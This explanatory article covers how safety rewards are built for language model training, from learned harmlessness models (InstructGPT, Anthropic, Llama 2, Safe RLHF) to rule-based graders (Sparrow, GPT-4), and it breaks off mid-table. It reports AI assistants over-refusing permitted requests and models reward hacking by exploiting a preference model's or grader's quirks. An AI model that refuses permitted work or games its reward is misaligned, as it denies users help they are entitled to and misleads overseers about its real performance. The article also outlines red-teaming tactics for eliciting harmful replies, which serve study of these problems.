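# Safety rewards for language models: from learned harmlessness models to rule-based rewards and rubric graders

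## How a reward trains a model, and why safety is hard to score

A safety reward is a number that scores how safe a language model's answer is. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek use it in the later stages of training, when the model can already write fluently, to shape how it behaves. Training pushes the model towards whatever scores highly, so flaws in the scoring tend to carry over into the model's behaviour. In 2022 and 2023 the score usually came from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers have since moved much of the scoring to language models that mark each answer against written rules, often in the same training run as mathematics and coding problems that a program can check.

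### Learning from examples and learning from scores

A language model that has only learned to predict web text tends to continue a question instead of answering it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning. People (or, these days, other models) write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model is trained to predict those answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This teaches the model to imitate good answers but gives it no feedback on which of its own answers are bad.

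Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own answers. One round goes like this:

1. The model in training receives a prompt and samples one or more answers.
2. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, the reward.
3. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that answers with high rewards become more likely and answers with low rewards less likely.
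4. The next round begins with the adjusted model.

Nobody has to write the ideal answer in advance. Somebody does have to recognise a better answer, or build something that can, and for safety that turns out to be the hard part. (Technical papers call the model in training "the policy", an unlucky word in a subject full of written safety policies.)

### Scores from human comparisons

The first widely used chat models took their rewards from human judgement, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstration answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine answers; ranking nine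 answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI trained a separate model on these comparisons to give any answer to a prompt a single score. Finally, this learned reward model scored new answers to 31,000 prompts without human involvement, and reinforcement learning trained the fine-tuned model to write higher-scoring answers. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

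The step from "this answer is better than that one" to a score uses a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a beats b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and the formula gives the probability that a person prefers answer a. Equal scores give 0.5, and a two-point lead for answer a gives about 0.88. To train the reward model, developers penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. If it scored answer a two points higher, the penalty is about 0.13 when the person chose a and about 2.13 when they chose b. The larger penalty shifts the reward model's weights much more.

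The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and no point on the scale marks where an answer becomes safe. It is also not obvious that such a score makes a good reward. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's early account of the method, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that there was "no good reason" to use the score directly, except that earlier work had done so. They suspected that a reward that punished bad behaviour more heavily would do more to improve a model's worst answers, but they did not try it.

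### From a reward to a change in the model

InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant were both trained with an algorithm called PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). PPO estimates how much better or worse an answer scored than expected, a gap called the "advantage". It makes the answer's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and stops pushing once their probability has moved a set distance from where the round began. To estimate the expected score, PPO trains another model alongside the language model, which takes extra memory and is hard to do well. Developers using PPO for RLHF usually also subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because a learned reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data.

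DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced a cheaper method in 2024 called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It does without the extra model. For each prompt the model in training writes a group of answers, and the average reward of the group serves as the expected score:

advantage of answer i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, explains that an answer's advantage is positive if it scores above the group mean and negative if it scores below. The model becomes more likely to write answers like the first and fourth, and less likely to write answers like the others. If only one answer had earned a 1, its advantage would have been about +1.73, so a rare success has a larger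 effect on the model. If all four had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time.

Because the comparison is purely relative, training can reinforce dangerous answers. Suppose four dangerous answers receive rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as when half the answers were perfect. Training therefore reinforces the two slightly less dangerous answers just as strongly. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which shrinks the advantages to −0.05 and +0.05 but still reinforces those two answers. They stop being reinforced only if the group includes an answer good enough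 to raise the mean to at least 0.2.

### Rewards with an answer key

GRPO became popular together with verifiable rewards, which come from a fixed check and need no judgement. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, a program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Lambert, who helped coin the term in 2024, describes the training procedure as sampling several answers to each question, updating the model towards the correct ones and repeating, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of passes over the same problems.

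Such a check takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It is also harder to exploit than a learned reward model, and many developers who train on verifiable rewards have dropped the penalty for diverging from the starting model.

### Why a safe answer has no answer key

Nothing comparable exists for safety. Whether an answer does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, which the text doesn't show. Ouyang and colleagues first had contractors mark whether each output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. Their example is toxic text, which is harmful coming from a customer-service chatbot but useful to someone building a toxicity filter. They switched to narrower questions that contractors could answer from the text alone, such as whether the output contains violent content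 or denigrates a protected class. These are easier to score, but they don't directly measure harm. A harmless history lesson can contain violent content, and a polite answer can explain how to make a poison.

People also disagree about which response is better. Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. At OpenAI, which screened its contractors and gave them detailed instructions, the contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. This disagreement limits how consistent a reward learned from such choices can be, though both figures cover comparisons of every kind, so neither isolates disagreement about safety.

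Refusals also make safety hard to score. Suppose the reward is 1 for an answer with nothing harmful in it and 0 for any other. A model that replies "I can't help with that" to every prompt gets a perfect score, even though it is useless, because the reward doesn't measure helpfulness. Bai and colleagues thought that such a reply was probably enough for a very good score on prompts designed to provoke harm, since the model only has to learn to spot a harmful request. Being helpful takes much more skill, so the model learns to refuse first.

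The result is over-refusal, which means declining a request that the developer's own rules allow. Lambert reproduces a well-known case from 2023, in which a user asks how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. The chatbot replies that it cannot advise on harming Linux processes "or any other living being". Anthropic's Claude 2.1 turned down a similar request about Python processes later that year. Lambert warns against blaming the training method alone, because the developers' choice of data and the standing instructions given to a deployed chatbot also played a part. Still, a reward for safety alone does not discourage refusals, so developers have to pair it with some measure of helpfulness and include many prompts that look dangerous but are not.

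### Scoring against a rubric

Many useful questions outside safety also lack an answer key. In medicine and science, for instance, a good answer has to be accurate, complete and relevant. Developers have turned to rubrics for these questions. A rubric is a list of written criteria, often with weights, and a grader is a language model that reads an answer and decides whether each criterion holds. The criteria usually differ from prompt to prompt, and a language model often writes them. Lambert reprints one set of instructions for writing science rubrics with 7 to 20 criteria per question, where essential criteria have weights of up to 5 and common mistakes ("pitfalls") have weights of −1 or −2.

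*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for turning the grader's yes-or-no decisions into a reward between 0 and 1. The formula adds the weights of the positive criteria that the answer meets to the weights of the pitfalls that it avoids, then divides by the total of all the weights. It ignores the minus signs on the pitfalls' weights throughout.

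Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol to take for a toothache. The rubric gives +3 for stating the maximum daily dose and +2 for warning that other medicines may also contain paracetamol. Suggesting more than the maximum is a pitfall with a weight of −5, and an answer earns 5 points by avoiding it. Ignoring signs, the weights total 10. An answer that states the maximum, omits the warning and avoids the pitfall scores (3 + 5) / 10 = 0.8. If it also says that a couple of extra tablets won't hurt, it loses the 5 points and scores 0.3.

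A refusal also scores 0.5, because it avoids the pitfall even though it meets neither positive criterion. An answer that covers everything and then recommends an overdose gets the same score. The obvious fix is to give the pitfall more weight, and the last column of the table shows the result when it is worth −15.

| Answer | Score with pitfall at −5 | Score with pitfall at −15 |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both criteria, avoids the pitfall | 1.0 | 1.0 |
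| Meets only the first, avoids the pitfall | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Refuses | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Meets both criteria, commits the pitfall | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Meets only the first, commits the pitfall | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The dangerous answers now score well below the refusal, as they should. But the refusal's score has risen to 0.75, so a model that is unsure of the correct dose has even less to gain by answering. The trade-off between safety and helpfulness remains, but the rubric's weights now set it, and developers can see and debate those weights. The grader also makes mistakes, and a model in training can exploit them to raise its reward without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

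### Four questions to ask of any safety reward

Four questions cover most of the important differences between systems for scoring safety. InstructGPT illustrates one set of possible answers.

1. What standard has the developer written down? It may be a sentence, a rubric for each prompt, or a safety specification, meaning a full account of what the model may output and how it should respond to risky requests. OpenAI wrote instructions for its contractors. These told them to put helpfulness first when they compared answers for training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so InstructGPT trained on one standard and sat its exam on another.
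2. Who or what applies the standard? At OpenAI the contractors did, for the comparisons. After that the learned reward model scored every answer, and it never had the instructions in front of it, only the choices that people had made under them.
3. Which text does the grader see? InstructGPT's reward model saw the prompt and the answer. Newer reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and the developer has to decide whether the grader reads that too. If it does, training shapes the reasoning as well as the answer.
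4. How does the safety score combine with other rewards? InstructGPT had no separate safety score; one number covered everything. Where there are two, the arithmetic matters. Give a refusal 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness: the average of the two is 0.5, and the product is 0.

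## Harmlessness models learned from comparisons, 2022–2023

Like InstructGPT, Anthropic's April 2022 assistant was trained with a single reward model. But Anthropic collected the comparisons for that model in two separate batches, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The way it collected the harmlessness comparisons caused many of the assistant's problems.

### Asking for the worse answer

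Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters. At each turn the model produced two responses, and the conversation continued from the one the worker picked. In the helpfulness version of the task, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness version, workers red-teamed the model, meaning they attacked it to find its faults, under instructions headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things". They tried to get help with something harmful, such as planning a bank robbery, or to provoke toxic language, and they picked the *more harmful* response.

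Anthropic suggested ways for workers to elicit harmful responses, such as thanking the assistant for yesterday's tips on getting away with a bank robbery and asking for a few more. It decided which workers to keep based on how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, not on whether its researchers agreed with their choices.

Bai and colleagues collected the comparisons in three rounds, with better models each time:

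| Where the responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several samples, chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models already trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

Almost all the harmlessness data therefore came from the initial model, while the helpfulness data kept up with the assistant as it improved.

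Anthropic calls its learned reward model a preference model. For the red-teaming pairs, it treated the response that the worker had *not* picked as the better one. The preference model took a conversation and a response as input and gave a single score. Bai and colleagues suspected that the model first learned to recognise the kind of conversation and then applied the matching standard. They used PPO to train the assistant on this score, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty was so small that they thought it might be unnecessary.

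### One score for two conflicting aims

To measure the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, Anthropic trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each and varied the mixture from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10 per cent. Models trained on only one kind of comparison scored well below chance, about 50 per cent, on the other kind, so they had learned something that was wrong for the other task. For example, a model that has learned only to give fuller answers a higher score would give the highest score to the fullest plan for a bank robbery.

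Training on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons largely resolved the conflict between the two for large preference models, which could reflect both in a single score. When Anthropic gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in the smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5 per cent in the largest (52 billion).

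Many early assistants trained on that score gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. When Anthropic tracked the two kinds of prompt separately, the assistant's harmlessness scores had risen to the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. Training had optimized too much for harmlessness and not enough for helpfulness.

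Bai and colleagues blamed the assistant's flat refusals on the instruction to pick the worse response. Each pick made the conversation worse, so after the first turn the data contained hardly any good replies to harmful requests. They wanted the assistant to act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining what is wrong with the request and perhaps talking the user out of it. But the comparisons could teach it only what to avoid, and it could avoid all of that by flatly refusing.

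Anthropic had its reasons for the instruction. It wanted to explore the model's weaknesses thoroughly. It had also noticed in early versions that workers who were trying to provoke harm sometimes got confused when they had to pick the least harmful response, and made mistakes. Its partial remedy was to use a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. The balance between safety and helpfulness thus depended on the mix of prompts, which is not a place where an outsider would think to look for a safety policy. (OpenAI's 2024 experiments also included a baseline trained on human data that refused too much.)

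The preference model was also exploitable. Anthropic split its data in half and trained a preference model on each half. One model supplied the reward for training an assistant, and the other only scored it. The two models gave similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model supplying the reward gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the assistant was learning that model's quirks. Larger preference models were more robust to this.

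The assistant trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness was still much harder to provoke into harmful responses than one trained for helpfulness alone. Crowdworkers also preferred its answers to those of hired professional writers about 57 per cent of the time, though Bai and colleagues thought many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions".

### Constitutional AI: critique and revision

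Eight months later, Anthropic tried to do without human harmlessness labels altogether. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced them with short written principles, together called a constitution. They objected to the labels partly because nobody can read tens of thousands of choices or summarize them in a form that a person could check or dispute. They used 16 principles in each of the method's two stages and said they chose them "in a fairly ad hoc manner".

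The first stage produces training examples for supervised fine-tuning. It starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which complies with most harmful requests.

1. The model answers a red-teaming prompt. Asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app called VeryEasyHack (which it has made up).
2. Anthropic's software draws a principle at random and asks the model to criticise its own answer accordingly. The model replies that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
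3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the problem, and now advises against the hacking.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with newly drawn principles, for four revisions in all.

Anthropic produced revised answers to 182,831 prompts. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model wrote the rest. Anthropic then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that the model would stay useful.

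The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In one example about shoplifting, the model's fourth critique was that a frank mention of the law might be too intense for young children. The user had not mentioned any children, but the principle about suitability for children had presumably just been drawn. Large models did almost as well when they revised without a critique, but Anthropic kept the critiques because they give people some view of the model's reasoning.

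### Constitutional AI: an AI picks the better answer

The second stage produces a reward. The fine-tuned model generates two answers to each red-teaming prompt. A separate language model, the feedback model, then receives the conversation, one randomly drawn principle and the two answers, labelled (A) and (B). One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Another is to choose the less harmful response, but not one that is too preachy.

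The feedback model's choice is a probability, not a plain vote. Suppose it gives "(A)" a probability of 0.28 as the next token and "(B)" 0.12. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.7 and 0.3, and the preference model trains on those fractions. With a fractional label p for answer A, the Bradley–Terry penalty becomes

penalty = −p · log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) · log σ(r_B − r_A)

and it is smallest when the gap between the scores, r_A − r_B, equals log(p / (1 − p)). A label of 0.7 therefore asks for a gap of about 0.85 points. Anthropic got much better results from these fractions than from rounding them to 0 or 1.

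Anthropic also tried letting the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. This improved its judgement but made its probabilities too extreme, because the model had usually picked an answer by the end of its reasoning and then gave that answer a probability close to 1. A label of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of about 4.6 points between the two responses' scores, and assistants trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. Anthropic therefore clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of it. Clamping to between 20 and 80 per cent helped slightly. Clamping to between 40 and 60 per cent, which limits the target gap to about 0.4 points, helped more. However, a clamped label still shows which response is preferred but loses most of the information about how strongly, so a flagrant case and a mild one get the same label.

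Anthropic then trained a single preference model on the 182,831 AI-labelled harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 human-labelled helpfulness comparisons. The remaining steps were the same as in April.

The constitution replaced only the human judgments of which of two answers was less harmful. People still judged helpfulness, and they had written many of the attack prompts. Training also still relied on a learned reward model. A feedback model used the principles to compare answers, but the preference model was trained only on the resulting labels. When the assistant wrote a new answer during reinforcement learning, nothing checked that answer against any principle.

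Over-training again caused problems, making some assistants overly harsh and leading others to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to red-teaming prompts. This time Anthropic could rewrite the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. After such a change, a developer still has to produce new labels and retrain the preference model, but doesn't have to hire people to relabel the data.

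### Did the AI labels beat the human ones?

Anthropic compared the constitutional assistants with two kinds trained on human feedback, one for helpfulness alone and one for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with two models at a time and picked the better response at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, which Anthropic converted into Elo ratings, as used in chess. The constitutional assistants were significantly more harmless than both kinds of human-feedback assistant, including at any given level of helpfulness. Using step-by-step reasoning to produce the labels made them slightly more harmless still, but slightly less helpful.

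The constitutional assistants were also almost never evasive. When a user asked about the best career path for a woman, the older assistant replied, "Sorry, I'm unable to provide responses to this". The constitutional one recommended any career she was passionate about and that used her talents.

But the comparison changed the judging standard as well as the training method. Anthropic had told these evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, but the workers who labelled the older assistant's training data had received no such instruction. The older assistant's harmlessness rating even fell in the later stages of training, and Bai and colleagues suspected that growing evasiveness was the reason. Anthropic had also trained a model to predict how harmful people would rate a conversation on a scale from 0 to 4. By this measure, the older assistant became steadily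 less harmful during training, as the constitutional ones did.

Anthropic did not run the cleaner test of giving human labellers the same 16 principles. The AI was also not clearly the better judge. On 438 test comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, language models that reasoned step by step approached the accuracy of preference models trained on human choices, and Anthropic expected models above 52 billion parameters to match them. The experiment is good evidence that AI labels can replace human harmlessness labels, but much weaker evidence that they are better, because a good part of the gain may have come from finally writing down that evasion is bad.

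### Llama 2: a safety score that overrides

Both of Anthropic's systems used a single model to score helpfulness and harmlessness together. In 2023 other developers scored the two separately and combined the scores with an explicit formula, which made the trade-off visible.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, for the chat version of its open-weight model. Annotators wrote prompts and compared pairs of responses under separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. For the safety data, annotators also recorded whether each response was safe. Meta discarded any pair in which the preferred response was unsafe and the other was safe, because it believed people should prefer the safer one.

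Each reward model gives a score between 0 and 1. Call the safety score R_s and the helpfulness score R_h. The combined score for an answer is

R = R_s, if Meta has tagged the prompt as risky or if R_s < 0.15
R = R_h, otherwise

Before using R as a reward, Meta converted it to log-odds, log(R / (1 − R)), rescaled the results, and subtracted the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. These steps don't change which of two answers has the higher R.

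Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain. One answer is thorough but recommends following an acid drain cleaner with bleach, which releases chlorine gas. The table gives invented scores for this answer, a careful answer and a refusal.

| Answer | R_h | R_s | R if the prompt is untagged | R if the prompt is tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, recommends the dangerous mixture | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
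| Careful and useful | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The rule works as it should on untagged prompts, where the dangerous answer gets no credit for being thorough and a refusal gets none for being safe. On tagged prompts, the refusal gets the higher reward because helpfulness no longer counts. Over-refusal therefore depends heavily on which prompts Meta tagged.

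The reward also changes abruptly at the cut-off. If the safety model had given the dangerous answer 0.20 instead of 0.05, the answer's reward on the untagged prompt would have jumped to 0.90, the highest of the three. On Meta's safety test set, 89 per cent of the answers that scored below the 0.15 cut-off were unsafe, but only 55 per cent of the unsafe answers scored that low. The method relies on tags to catch the rest, and people are unlikely to tag a question about drains.

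Splitting the reward model in two improved accuracy only slightly. The safety model agreed with annotators on 64.5 per cent of the safety comparisons, against 62.8 per cent for the helpfulness model, which had also been trained on some safety data. Most of the errors were on comparisons where annotators saw little difference between the responses. When they had marked one response as significantly better, the safety model agreed with them 94.3 per cent of the time. The main benefit of the split was that Meta could change the threshold or the tags without retraining either reward model.

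### Safe RLHF: a price on harm

For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University had annotators check each answer against 14 categories of harm and mark it safe only if it passed all of them. The annotators then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They used the harmlessness rankings and the safe-or-unsafe labels to train a *cost model*, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers.

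The labels give the scale a fixed boundary between safe and unsafe, which comparisons alone cannot do. For a pair in which answer w is more harmful than answer l, the cost model's penalty is

−log σ(C_w − C_l) − log σ(s_w · C_w) − log σ(s_l · C_l)

where C is an answer's cost and s is +1 if annotators called the answer harmful and −1 if they called it harmless. The first term is the familiar Bradley–Terry comparison. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it, so that zero becomes the boundary. Both parts turned out to matter. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less.

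With a meaningful zero, they could state the aim as a constraint: make the average reward as high as possible while keeping the average cost, plus a safety margin d, at or below zero. The standard way to handle such a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which works as an adjustable price on harm:

minimise over the model, and maximise over λ ≥ 0: −(average reward) + λ · (average cost + d)

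In effect, each answer's reward is R − λC, where R is its helpfulness reward and C is its harm cost. Training alternates between updating the model and updating λ. If the average cost exceeds the limit, λ rises, which increases the penalty for harm, and it falls again once the average cost is back within the limit.

The three answers about the drain show why the weight on cost matters. Their rewards and costs are again invented, and these scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

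| Answer | R | C | R − λC at λ = 0.1 | at λ = 1 | at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, recommends the dangerous mixture | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 1 | −7 |
| Careful and useful | 2 | −1 | 2.1 | 3 | 7 |
| Refusal | −1 | −2 | −0.8 | 1 | 9 |

When harm is too cheap the dangerous answer wins, and when it is too expensive the refusal does. Dai and colleagues found much the same pattern when they fixed the price in advance. They tried seven values. Prices of 0.5 and below, or 5 and above, sacrificed one aim to the other. Prices of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjustable version, with GPT-4 as the judge. (For GPT-5, OpenAI would multiply safety by helpfulness instead of subtracting a cost.)

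Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses from a small model, Alpaca-7B, fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent on the researchers' own test prompts, as labelled by their crowdworkers. Human evaluators also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. The large drop in harmful responses can't be attributed entirely to the adjustable penalty on harm, because from the second round onwards the researchers also attacked the model themselves and added the successful attacks to the training prompts.

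Annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69.00 per cent of helpfulness judgements and 66.53 per cent of safety judgements, compared with 61.65 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. Some of the disagreement in earlier data may therefore have come from people weighing the two aims differently rather than from different views about what is harmful.

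The weakness of Safe RLHF's constraint is that it limits only the average cost of a model's answers. Dai and colleagues first required *every* answer to have a cost of zero or less, then relaxed this because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee it. Under the relaxed version, three very safe answers with costs of −2 can offset one dangerous answer with a cost of 5, since the average is −0.25. A model can therefore meet the constraint by being very safe on easy prompts while still giving some dangerous answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit, and replaces that limit with one meant to hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the separate reward and cost but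 applies the trade-off while the model is generating its answer, without changing the model's weights.

### What Anthropic discloses about its current training

Anthropic has published far less about how it trains its recent models than it did about these research assistants. The system card (safety report) released with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 listed human feedback, Constitutional AI and the training of selected character traits among the methods used. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new, much longer constitution for Claude. According to the announcement, Claude uses it to produce several kinds of training data, including model responses and rankings of possible responses.

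Anthropic may still train a preference model, since such models learn from rankings, but neither the card's summary of training nor the announcement confirms this. The constitution is public, but Anthropic has not disclosed how it turns the text into a reward. The two documents also omit how many of the comparisons come from people, how Anthropic weighs harmlessness against other rewards, and whether a grader's input ever includes the constitution when it scores an answer during reinforcement learning.

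## Graders that judge one rule at a time: Sparrow and GPT-4

DeepMind showed a scoring model written rules before Constitutional AI did. It used this method in September 2022 with Sparrow, a research chatbot that could search the web for evidence. To make Sparrow helpful, correct and harmless, DeepMind broke those aims into specific rules and asked people about each one separately. Six months later, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with a grader that applied written rules without any training on human labels for those rules.

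### Sparrow: breaking one rule on purpose

Sparrow was built on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. It has 23 rules, according to *Google’s Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Some forbid harmful language such as threats, insults and stereotypes. Others require Sparrow to stay on topic, avoid repeating itself and not pretend to be human. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) says the company's researchers based the rules on existing studies of harmful language and on advice from experts.

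The rules became a reward in four steps:

1. A participant receives one rule, such as the one against pretending to be human, and chats with Sparrow in the hope of tricking it into a violation.
2. People label whether Sparrow broke that rule.
3. DeepMind fine-tunes a separate copy of Chinchilla on the labels. This rule model takes in a conversation and a rule, and estimates how likely it is that Sparrow broke the rule.
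4. During reinforcement learning, the rule model scores Sparrow's new replies.

Judging whether a chatbot claimed to be a person is much easier than judging which of two replies is more harmful, and the answer is in the text. The labels "broken" and "not broken" also mark a fixed boundary, as the safe-or-unsafe labels in Safe RLHF would a year later, so each label has meaning without a comparison to another reply. Trying to make the chatbot break a named rule also produces examples of violations, such as threats, that rarely come up in ordinary conversation.

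Sparrow's rule model combines features of both kinds of scoring. It was trained on human labels, like the reward models in the previous section, but its input also included the relevant rule. Constitutional AI's preference model, trained three months later, scored answers without a principle in its input.

Following the rules doesn't make a chatbot useful, so DeepMind trained a second reward model on preferences. Participants saw several replies to the same question, some with evidence from the web and some without, and picked the one they liked most. Reinforcement learning then used both models' scores. A simplified version of the combined reward is

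reward = preference score − w · (sum of the estimated probabilities that each rule was broken)

where w sets the price of a violation. The arithmetic is much like Safe RLHF's, but the penalty comes in 23 parts. If the model starts refusing too much, a developer can look up which rule is responsible.

In an example DeepMind published, a user asks Sparrow how to hotwire a car. Sparrow declines, on the grounds that it was trained not to give advice that could lead to breaking the law, and offers to talk about something else.

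### How well the rules held

Participants who tried to trick the trained Sparrow into breaking a rule succeeded 8 per cent of the time. DeepMind reports that its original dialogue model broke the rules "roughly 3x more often". *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot* gives the original model's rate as 20 per cent, or two and a half times Sparrow's. The drop is substantial either way, but it should not be credited to the rule model alone, because Sparrow, unlike the original model, also had preference training.

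Training slightly increased gender stereotyping, even though Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes. DeepMind measured this with the Winogender sentences, on a scale from −1 (every reply challenges the stereotype) to 1 (every reply reinforces it). Chinchilla scored 0.06 and Sparrow 0.10. One likely explanation is that the rule model judged one conversation at a time. A chatbot breaks no rule by making the nurse a woman in one story, and the bias shows only when it does so in most stories.

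DeepMind called the rules preliminary and Sparrow a proof of concept. Geoffrey Irving, one of its researchers, said in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn’t deploying its new AI chatbot* that the long-term goal was to handle many more rules. He expected them to become "somewhat hierarchical", with a few general rules and many details about particular cases. With Sparrow's method that would take a lot of human work, because people have to try to make the model break each new rule and then label the results.

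### GPT-4: the rules go into the prompt

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes ordinary RLHF as the main method for shaping the model's behaviour. After this training, the model still sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused innocuous requests. OpenAI partly blamed its instructions to the contractors, which didn't fully specify how to handle some kinds of request.

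Its remedy was an additional reward, which it called a rule-based reward model (RBRM). Despite the name, OpenAI did not train a new model for this. The RBRM is GPT-4 itself, prompted to act as a classifier. It is "zero-shot", meaning that it works from instructions alone, with no labelled examples. It receives up to three things:

- the user's prompt, which is optional
- the answer from the model in training
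- a rubric, written by people, in the form of a multiple-choice question about the answer

In OpenAI's simplest example, the rubric has four options: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (for example, evasive or rambling), an answer with disallowed content, and a safe answer that doesn't refuse. The grader picks one, and its choice determines the reward. OpenAI used this reward only on a subset of the training prompts.

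The same option can earn opposite rewards, depending on the prompt. OpenAI rewarded refusals on prompts it had classified as requests for harmful content, and answers that did not refuse on prompts it had classified as safe. The grader doesn't have to decide whether a request is dangerous, because OpenAI's moderation classifier, GPT-4 and human reviewers had already sorted the prompts into categories. Most of the prompts came from users who had consented, and others came from red-teamers, existing datasets and language models. As with Llama 2's tags, misclassifying a harmless prompt as harmful would teach the model to over-refuse, even if the grader were accurate.

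OpenAI had its models rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that were as similar as possible, to make it harder for GPT-4 to earn reward by relying on keywords. To give an invented example, "How do I build a pipe bomb?" might become "How do police make a pipe bomb safe?" The RBRM then checked whether GPT-4 refused the harmless version, so a model that refused every prompt containing the word "bomb" would lose reward.

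### One prompt through the four classes

One of the report's test prompts is "How can I create a bomb?" An early version of GPT-4 replied with a general overview of the steps. The table shows four possible answers, with invented scores. The first column of numbers gives the ordinary reward model's score, which in this example is too high for long, informative answers. The second gives the reward for the class that the grader chose. The last two give the sum of these scores, with the class reward multiplied by a weight of 0.5 or 1.

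| Answer and class | Reward model | Class reward | Total, weight 0.5 | Total, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" (refusal, desired style) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| A lecture on violence, then a change of subject (refusal, undesired style) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
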